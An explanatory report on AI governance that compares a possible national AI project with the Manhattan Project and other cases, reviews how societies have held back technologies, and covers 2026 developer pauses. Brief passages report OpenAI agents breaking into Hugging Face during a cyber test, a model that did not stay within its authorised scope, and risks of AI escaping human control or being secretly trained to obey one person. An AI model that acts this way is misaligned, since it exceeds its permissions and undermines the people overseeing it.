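Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than people expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026, and South Africa built six bombs before dismantling them. Enriching uranium became much cheaper, so its cost cannot explain the slow spread. After the war, small teams built working centrifuges that were about 50 times as efficient as the Manhattan Project's methods, and Pakistan later used centrifuges to make its first bombs. But enrichment plants and reactors are hard to hide, and most countries have accepted inspections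 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. American protection gave allies less reason to build bombs, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Falling costs made the bomb affordable to many more countries than chose to build it. AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that few companies can make them, but AI models, unlike uranium, can be downloaded.

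### A private rival and a cancelled collider

The Human Genome Project, which was run by governments, faced a private competitor. American agencies started the project in 1990 with a plan to read all human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. Laboratories in Europe, Japan and China also took part, as did the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, Celera, that planned to do the same work in three years for about $300 million.

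Celera broke the whole genome into random fragments, read them with new machines and used computers to fit them together. The public project worked more slowly, mapping large pieces first and then reading each one. Its leaders responded to Celera by concentrating the work in a few large centres and bringing their deadlines forward. The two sides announced drafts together in June 2000. The public project finished in April 2003, two years early and for about $2.7 billion.

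Celera's costs were low partly because the public project shared its data. Public laboratories posted new DNA sequences online within 24 hours, and Celera combined them with its own. It reserved its own data for paying customers, much as AI developers now keep their model weights private. The economist Heidi Williams later found that Celera's restrictions reduced research and product development on the affected genes by 20–30%, even though they lasted only until the public project had sequenced the same genes. A state project that publishes its results can help a private follower and also limit how long that follower can charge for access.

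The Superconducting Super Collider had no rival close enough to worry Congress. In 1987 the US government planned this particle accelerator as an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, costing $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate was over $11 billion, foreign governments had contributed little of the money Congress expected from them, and the Cold War was over. Congress cancelled the collider that October, after the builders had spent about $2 billion and dug some 23 kilometres of tunnel. CERN, a European laboratory funded by regular contributions from its member states, then took the lead in particle physics and found the Higgs particle in 2012 with a smaller collider.

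Congress cancelled the collider after its cost estimate rose 2.5-fold, but kept funding the Manhattan Project, which cost about fifteen times its first estimate, although over a longer period. War and secrecy explain the difference more than good management does. An AI project on the same scale could hardly be kept secret, because people would notice the data centres and the disappearance of commercial models. To keep its funding, it would need a threat that Congress took seriously through several elections.

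### Overruns in large projects

Cost increases like the collider's are common. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner give figures for more than 16,000 of them in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The average overrun depends heavily on the type of project:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
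|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Fossil-fuel power stations | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Average overruns don't show how bad the worst cases are. About one IT project in six goes badly wrong, and these exceed their budgets by 447% on average. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute the good record of solar power to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders improve as they work, and a mistake with one panel does not stop the rest.

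A data centre is built more like a solar farm than a nuclear power station, with rows of identical racks in similar halls. xAI built its first Colossus site in just over four months. But a data centre also needs a power supply, and training a model at an untried scale is more like a risky software project. Forecasts of how many chips a company will install therefore deserve more trust than forecasts of when it will have a particular capability.

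### What a national AI project could buy

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated what such a project might achieve. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or 1960s NASA did at its peak. At 2025 prices, that is $122 billion or $244 billion a year.

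They estimated the largest possible training run in two ways. In the first, the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If all the chips then train one model for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, they perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second method adds up the AI chips that the United States would have by the end of 2027 if sales followed their trend, about 27 million H100-equivalents, which gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two. It is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and they thought a national project could reach it two years earlier than the existing trend would.

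These chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Very large power stations have usually taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders first. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would run short before power did.

They did not predict that a national project would happen, and they gave several reasons why it might fall short. A war over Taiwan, which might prompt the project, could also cut off its chips. A sudden government order would push up prices. A thousandfold jump in scale also requires a series of test runs, which extra money cannot shorten much. With a fixed budget, a cost overrun of 73%, the average for IT projects, would reduce the compute bought to 58% of the plan. That would set the project back by only about five months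 if compute would otherwise quadruple every year.

Private spending has since overtaken the assumed state budgets. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned capital expenditure of $720–740 billion for 2026, about three times the larger state budget of $244 billion a year. Not all of that is for AI development, and a single developer still has much less. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about a fifth of the larger state budget.

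But if OpenAI, which had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, continued to quadruple its compute every year, it would have 27 million at the end of 2027, the same as the imagined national project. It would use most of them for customers, experiments and reinforcement learning rather than for a single training run.

A government could still add the power to pool what private companies own. The five leading American developers together had perhaps 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. With fourfold yearly growth, merging them would put the new project about eleven months ahead of where OpenAI would otherwise be. Berg and Ho also estimate that pooling alone would gain about a year. The gain would come only once, and a badly run merger could easily waste it.

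### One project or several

The most detailed public analysis of whether to merge Western AGI projects is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, but stresses how uncertain this is. Supporters of a single project disagree with Forethought on four points.

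A single project would end the race between Western companies, and with it the pressure to neglect safety. Forethought answers that regulation could also slow that race, and that rivals have reasons to expose each other's failings and sell safer products. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead, and the project could use the extra time to slow down at a dangerous stage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead over authoritarian states matters for both security and safety. But China might respond by merging its own developers, stealing more technology or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause.

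**Security.** A single project has fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it is also a more valuable target. The government could instead require or provide strong security for several companies. Ord names at least four Soviet spies who worked inside the Manhattan Project, so a single government project can still be infiltrated. The security case for a single project depends on whether the required security is so high that a government could provide it only once, which nobody outside the intelligence services can say.

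If AI projects merged into one, no competitor would have the skill and the motive to notice wrongdoing, such as a model secretly trained to obey one person. The merged project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. Forethought considers the risk of misuse the strongest argument against merging, because in the extreme case a small group could use the project to take over the government. Supporters of merging worry more about accidents, because each additional project is another chance for someone to build a system that escapes human control.

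**Oversight.** A government project would answer to elected leaders, while companies answer mainly to shareholders, but the Manhattan Project shows that this oversight can be weak. Its leaders kept Congress uninformed and told the scientists not to discuss policy. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without a full warning. The petition never reached President Truman, and many of the signatories lost their jobs. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to basic training and safety tests, and letting many companies adapt and sell its models. It doubts that such limits would hold once the project was powerful, because a government can cancel its own rules more easily than it can recreate competitors.

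Rising training costs need not reduce the number of developers to one, and a government that wants control can hire private companies, as it does for fighter aircraft. This weakens some supporters' argument that a merger will happen anyway, so it is better to plan for a good one. The historical cases bear out Forethought's concern about oversight and give little support to the claim that one project would keep its secrets.

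An international project might reduce the danger that one government misuses AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option, and its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, though the group describes most of this work as unfinished. One model it discusses is Intelsat, the consortium that Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members paid for the system and voted roughly in proportion to their use of it, which initially gave the United States a majority. Similar terms would make an AGI project easier for the United States to join but less attractive to other countries. China would be unlikely to accept them, so the race with China could continue. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if progress then became fast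 enough, which makes the division of votes even more important.

Joint projects can also be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union and six countries are building in France, was meant to start in 2016, but its managers now plan to begin research in 2034. A similar delay would leave a joint AI project far behind any company outside it.

### What governments had done by late 2026

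No government had merged its frontier developers. In the United States, the Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, and an executive order of November 2025 did the same for its Genesis Mission. The mission connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and data for scientific research. It works with private developers but leaves them in charge of their own models.

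China's government spends mainly on the supply of chips. Its third national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The European Union announced in 2025 that it would raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total. OpenAI had more than three times that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, although the gap would be smaller if the gigafactories used chips newer than the H100.

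Governments have been quicker to control who may use private companies' models than to set up state-run projects. The US order that made Anthropic switch off its two best models in June 2026 required no public money and no new project. The US government's main agreement with AI companies, the White House accord of September, is voluntary and leaves the companies separate.

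## When societies have held back valuable technologies

Governments, scientists and voters have sometimes held back technologies that they could have developed and that promised large benefits. People disagree about whether such restraint can do more than delay a technology.

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless they effectively stop doing science and engineering. On this view, funding choices affect only the timing, because general progress can make even a neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom writes that the conjecture could be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if people were able to develop a technology but never did.

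The conjecture has no deadline, so a delay of fifty years doesn't contradict it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the stronger claim that societies can delay or regulate technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but cannot forgo them. As evidence, they point out that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and standing armies. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusion.

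Simultaneous discovery suggests that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a whole society objects, since nobody was trying to stop the development of aluminium, for example. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago argues that people have steered technology before and may be able to do it again. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, regard such disputes about the history of technology as more philosophical than factual. Case studies are unlikely to settle these disputes, but they show what it took to hold particular technologies back.

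### Geoengineering

The most detailed studies are by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He looked for cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly affect others. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) begins with the idea of spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. The direct cost would be $1–10 billion a year, and the cooling could be worth $1–10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century. Side effects such as weaker solar power might cost up to about $100 billion a year.

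Whoever paid for geoengineering would gain far less than the world as a whole. Heninger thinks large countries are the most likely to act, and estimates the net benefit to one of them at about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the worldwide benefit. Coastal cities could protect themselves with levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies could perhaps afford geoengineering, but they would gain little and might face a backlash.

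Opponents have blocked geoengineering at an early stage. Until 2006 the subject was taboo among climate scientists, who published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing over 50 papers a year. But between 2010 and Heninger's study in March 2023, researchers tried to arrange two outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles, and neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, public funders tended to follow their advice, and environmental groups persuaded advisory committees and governments to stop individual projects. Governments also seem unwilling to use an untested technology.

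AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the restraint on solar radiation modification from 1974, when the idea was first proposed, or from 2006, when the taboo on research ended. The restraint has continued since the paper appeared. Many American state legislatures considered bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). The lack of experiments is better evidence of restraint than the fact that no country has started spraying, which is hardly surprising while the damage from warming is still fairly low.

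### Nuclear power

Countries have treated nuclear power very differently. France committed to it after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate. In 2023, AI Impacts compared four countries and reported that France got 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

The United States almost stopped building nuclear power plants without ever deciding to give up nuclear power. Local protesters defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, and similar protests elsewhere grew into a national movement. The movement could not win a ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes for plants already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. From 1979 until 2013, when work began on two reactors in Georgia, nobody started a reactor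 that was later completed. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended the rules to have this effect or the commission had no reason to care about cost.

To estimate what the country lost, he assumes that under different rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If a fifth of that moved from coal to nuclear, the direct saving would be

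0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

The switch would also prevent around 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution and $30 billion of climate damage. Replacing gas with nuclear power instead would save almost no money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths. The assumed $20 is optimistic because it requires construction costs like South Korea's, which are a quarter of American ones.

In Germany the decision was openly political. Angela Merkel's government decided to close every nuclear plant after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and mass protests at home, and the last one shut in April 2023. A study that Heninger cites found that closing half of them led each year to $1.6 billion in higher operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth $0.2 billion. Italian voters voted against nuclear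 power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and in 2011, 94% of them rejected a plan to bring it back.

Restraint on nuclear power has since weakened in the United States. The Trump administration is expanding earlier subsidies with grants, guarantees and executive orders, according to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* attributes the revival almost entirely to the AI industry's demand for electricity.

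### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait until enough participants catch it naturally. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have delivered the first COVID-19 vaccines two months sooner. Over 25 months, the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million people there, an average of $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths every two months. Heninger estimates the worldwide loss from the delay at trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more. A second method, which compares American deaths before and after the vaccines arrived, gives a U.S. loss of only 20,000 lives.

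The two months depend on an optimistic timetable. Preparing a challenge trial typically takes at least 12 to 18 months, with a minimum of eight. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and two of testing would have ended in November, when Pfizer announced the results of its ordinary trial. Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July. But a study cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* found that challenge trials would have saved between one and eight months.

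Heninger thinks that finishing a vaccine two months sooner would probably have brought Pfizer or Moderna billions of dollars in extra profit, and 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials. In the United States, however, medical research needs approval from ethics committees called institutional review boards, which Congress created in 1974 after a series of scandals, including hepatitis experiments on mentally disabled children. A board may become infamous for approving a harmful study but gets little credit for a discovery, and researchers cannot appeal against its decisions.

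This restraint is only partial. Review boards have approved dozens of challenge trials for diseases such as malaria and influenza. Researchers also ran one for COVID-19, but only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

### A pause that scientists chose

In 1974, biologists paused some of their research on recombinant DNA, which they had recently learned to make by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, mainly those that would add DNA from tumour viruses to bacteria or give bacteria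 toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

Scientists' voluntary pause on some genetic engineering experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as no harm appeared. By 1978, researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

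Several circumstances made the pause easier to keep. The laboratories were few, published their results and often depended on the same funders, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The letter named particular experiments and called for a meeting to decide what should happen next, so scientists gave up little by waiting. These conditions would have been much harder to meet a few years later, when companies were competing to sell the results and the NIH rules bound only those who took the agency's money.

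### A treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate and signed the treaty, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

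In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but learned its true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that the treaty on chemical weapons, by contrast, has a fairly effective enforcement body. He thinks the taboo on biological weapons still limits their spread. The United States gave up its own biological weapons programme in 1969, before the convention existed. But the taboo did not protect against a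 government that was willing to lie and controlled what outsiders could see.

### Which conditions recur

The table compares the five cases. The columns on capable actors and on how easily others could detect a breach are rough judgements.

| Case | Reward | Capable actors | Ease of seeing a breach | Who would bear the harm | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Trillions of dollars a year for the world, about $10 billion for a large country | Large countries, perhaps a few companies | Easy at full scale | People everywhere | Since 1974 or 2006 |
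| Nuclear power | Billions to tens of billions of dollars a year per country, and many lives | Dozens of countries | Very easy | Mainly people near the plants | About 35 years without a successful new start in the US; since 1987 in Italy |
| Challenge trials | Trillions of dollars for the world, perhaps billions for a company | A few vaccine makers at a time | Easy, because regulators examine the trials | Volunteers | Partial since 1974 |
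| Recombinant DNA | Large but distant | A small number of laboratories at first | Hard until publication | Laboratory staff, then the public | Seven months |
| Soviet biological weapons | An uncertain military advantage | Probably dozens of countries | Very hard without inspections | Foreign populations, and Soviet citizens in an accident | Not at all |

In this table, a technology's total value predicts little about restraint, which lasted for decades in the two cases with the largest worldwide benefits. The value one actor can keep seems to matter more, and for geoengineering that was a small part of the total. Rick Korzekwa, who reviewed Heninger's cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, considers this difference the biggest reason to doubt them. The incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. He also questions whether Pfizer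 or Moderna would have earned more from an earlier vaccine, since demand was not changing that quickly.

In the three long cases, the review boards, safety regulators and research funders who could say no risked blame if something went wrong and gained little if it went well. In the Soviet case, the same government signed the treaty and ran the weapons programme, so no independent body could refuse permission.

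It also helped if the technology was hard to hide. Sandberg, who compared a wider set of bans, finds that they can work if the equipment is large, expensive and visible, if few people want the technology, or if a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when none of these conditions holds. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but software was too easy to copy and send abroad. It is easier to stop open research and business than to stop people using a technology, because scientists need funding and companies fear lawsuits.

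Stopping an early step in a technology's development can hold back everything that follows. Without outdoor experiments, there is little evidence that geoengineering is safe, and opponents can cite that lack of evidence as a reason not to use it. Similarly, companies that build few nuclear reactors don't learn to build them cheaply.

Disasters can also turn public opinion against a technology, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did with nuclear power. Korzekwa is unsure how much such events cause restraint and how much they give existing opponents a memorable example. The scientists behind the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA research acted without an accident to prompt them.

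### How common restraint is

According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers looked for possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then picked promising ones to study. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works but a poor way to learn how often it works, which depends on the total number of attempts. For example, 160 successes would make success normal if there had been 200 attempts, but rare if there had been 10,000.

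The same problem affects a much longer list by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, who has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment and says that many need much more analysis. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", an early Soviet version of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It also counts most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered and then gave up.

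Maas explains that such cases are easy to overlook because people remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, while plans that were never carried out end up in footnotes. Many left no public record, so even his long list may be incomplete. Where a record exists, historians may wrongly conclude that the technology was never viable and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it, when the real reason was a treaty, public pressure or fear of the risks.

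This answers part of the objection. Forgotten successes would make restraint look rarer than it is, but forgotten failures would make it look more common, and nobody has counted either. Some of Maas's examples are also doubtful cases of restraint. He includes the flying shuttle, a weaving tool that nobody thought of for thousands of years. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, although weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, and that some governments dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant.

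In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger makes the more modest claim that restraint is possible. He agrees that most technologies face no ban and that effective bans take a concerted effort, but a few solid cases are enough to refute people who call restraint impossible.

### Restraint or poor economics

Some of these technologies might have failed without any opposition. The blog Noahpinion argues that nuclear power lost because solar power and batteries got much cheaper and it did not. According to AIER, new American subsidies in 2005 led to four reactor projects, but the owners abandoned two during construction and finished the other two late and far over budget.

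Korzekwa replies that the high cost partly results from restraint. New technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them, and nuclear power seems to have followed this pattern until about 1970. Then regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, so companies had fewer chances to learn. South Korea's costs did not rise as they did elsewhere, which suggests that expensive reactors are not inevitable. But costs rose in most other countries too, so American rules cannot be the whole explanation.

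Germany is a better test because its government closed plants that were already running. Most of the cost of nuclear power is in construction, which the owners had paid for long before. High building costs therefore cannot explain the closures, though they might explain why a country builds no new plants.

Barnett and colleagues argue instead that countries could restrain nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams supply the same electricity at a similar price. They accept that human cloning is an exception to their claim, but any competitive advantage from it would take decades or longer to appear, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Sandberg likewise attributes the success of the cloning ban to low demand. Vaccine makers also had a substitute, since ordinary trials worked. These cases are therefore weak evidence about a technology that offers an immediate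 advantage and has no good substitute.

### Military rivals

As an example of that kind of technology, Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Heninger considers the evidence mixed, because many countries that could have built them did not. Nobody has tested a more powerful bomb than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, and he thinks testing bans are probably part of the reason.

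Rivals have also agreed to ban some weapons in advance. A 1977 treaty prohibits the use of weather modification in war, and a 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people. But weather modification had worked poorly when the United States tried it in Vietnam, and armies had plenty of other weapons. Teller's giant bomb would have added little to the existing US arsenal. No country in these cases gave up a weapon that it expected to decide a war.

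The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests how a race can undermine an agreement. Neither side could verify what the other was doing, and some Soviet officials reportedly assumed the Americans were cheating too. Heninger concedes that this case counts against his argument.

He still doubts that a technology simply moves to whichever country allows it. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few places with the right money, skills and laws, which are hard to recreate elsewhere. A small Chinese reactor that opened in 2021 was based on a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988. Copying an existing technology is much easier, so a government may be able to prevent an invention but not its spread.

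Opponents of a long pause in AI development have argued that it would eventually require a worldwide police state. Heninger compares them to someone in 1978 who learns that no American reactor begun after that year will be finished until 2023 and expects the cause to be a war or a dictatorship. Ordinary regulation was enough to cause that gap. However, most of the pauses in his evidence have lasted about 50 years, and he says there is far less evidence about pauses as long as 1,000 years.

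### How AI scores on the same conditions

AI meets some of the conditions that made restraint easier, but not the most important ones.

| Condition | AI | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Very large, with models on sale at every stage of development | Much harder |
| Capable actors | Three or four at the frontier, dozens some way behind | Easier at the frontier, harder for older capabilities |
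| Ease of seeing a breach | Large data centres are visible, but their use and copied weights are not | Mixed |
| Who would bear the harm | Mostly people outside the company, possibly everyone | Gives outsiders a reason to intervene, but developers less reason to stop |
| How long restraint could last | Until better methods make scarce chips unnecessary | Probably shorter than for nuclear power |

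The largest obstacle to restraint in AI is the reward for developing it. Developers can keep much of what their models earn, whereas most of the benefit of geoengineering would go to other countries. Maas writes that restraint was easier when a technology took long, uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, or when one institution controlled it. AI developers can sell products during development, and no single institution controls the technology. There are also few substitutes for a system that could do most kinds of work.

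The best argument that advanced AI could be restrained is the concentrated supply of chips. Heninger notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, so few organisations would have to cooperate. A frontier data centre is also at least as hard to hide as a power station. But Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI system may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. Once the model exists, its developer or a thief can also send it anywhere as a file.

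Partial restraint may also protect less against the dangers of AI than against those of nuclear power. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so stopping most plants prevents most of the harm. But Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, limits on AI that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still not be good enough.

Better methods would also weaken any limit on hardware. Suppose governments banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and enforced the ban perfectly. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, after five years developers could match the result of a 10²⁶ FLOP run with 243 times less compute, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is slightly less compute than the decentralised training run for Covenant-72B used in early 2026.

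Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause because money and talented people would move to other industries. This is plausible if the pause makes AI unprofitable. But if the pause covers only the largest training runs, developers can still sell the models they are allowed to train, and every improvement in their methods makes those models better or cheaper.

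## What has restrained AI development so far

In 2026, the leading developers delayed several of their own training runs and releases, usually by a few weeks. Each delay applied to only one company, and that company could end it. Governments have mostly acted on the release and use of models, while local opponents have mostly tried to stop the building of data centres.

### Pauses by developers

In September 2023, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its models. The version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

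OpenAI's pauses followed an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the September pause had "a real competitive cost", but they give no figure.

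Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so any pause in its development after late September lasted no more than eight weeks.

Anthropic then delayed a training run, though no accident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also published on 30 November, the company's chief executive announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

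| Measure | What it limited | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Development without adequate safeguards | September 2023 to February 2026 |
| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos | General release | February to June 2026 |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning before release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Under eight weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra |
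| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Until a successor came out in November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | The start of one training run | At least six weeks from November |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks, or 1.6 at twice that pace.

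That is an upper limit, because Anthropic's other work continues during the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted smaller experiments will continue and make up some of the lost time. The delay also affects a fairly small part of Anthropic's compute. If pretraining takes 7% of it, as SemiAnalysis projects for Anthropic and OpenAI together, six weeks of pretraining cost about $320 million at the company's late-2026 rate of spending. Anthropic can also use those chips for other work in the meantime.

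Diverting staff may be the larger burden. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. It says it will extend the delay if security is not good enough by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company never published the original start date and it alone decides when the safeguards are ready. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would be a legal risk. The post therefore accepts that there was a real delay, but is less impressed by its size, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out in September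 and November as usual.

Anthropic probably sacrificed more by holding back Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had likely given up a significant part of a several-month lead. The decision limited sales but not necessarily research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Safety may not be the only motive for such delays. In August, cynics suspected two others, runaway costs before a stock-market listing and a shortage of compute (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Both are plausible given Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter, but neither explains why the company would move engineers away from work that brings in revenue.

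### Proposals for common limits

A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, so developers have asked for limits that apply to all of them. In July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short letter that had 1,171 signatures in a later count. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, which they think the world lacks, but they don't call for a slowdown itself.

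Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed on 12 September and proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would then manage the pace of development together. Finally, the United States would seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators.

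In the second essay, Amodei outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The first three would give outsiders information and let a regulator block the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Only the last two would limit development directly.

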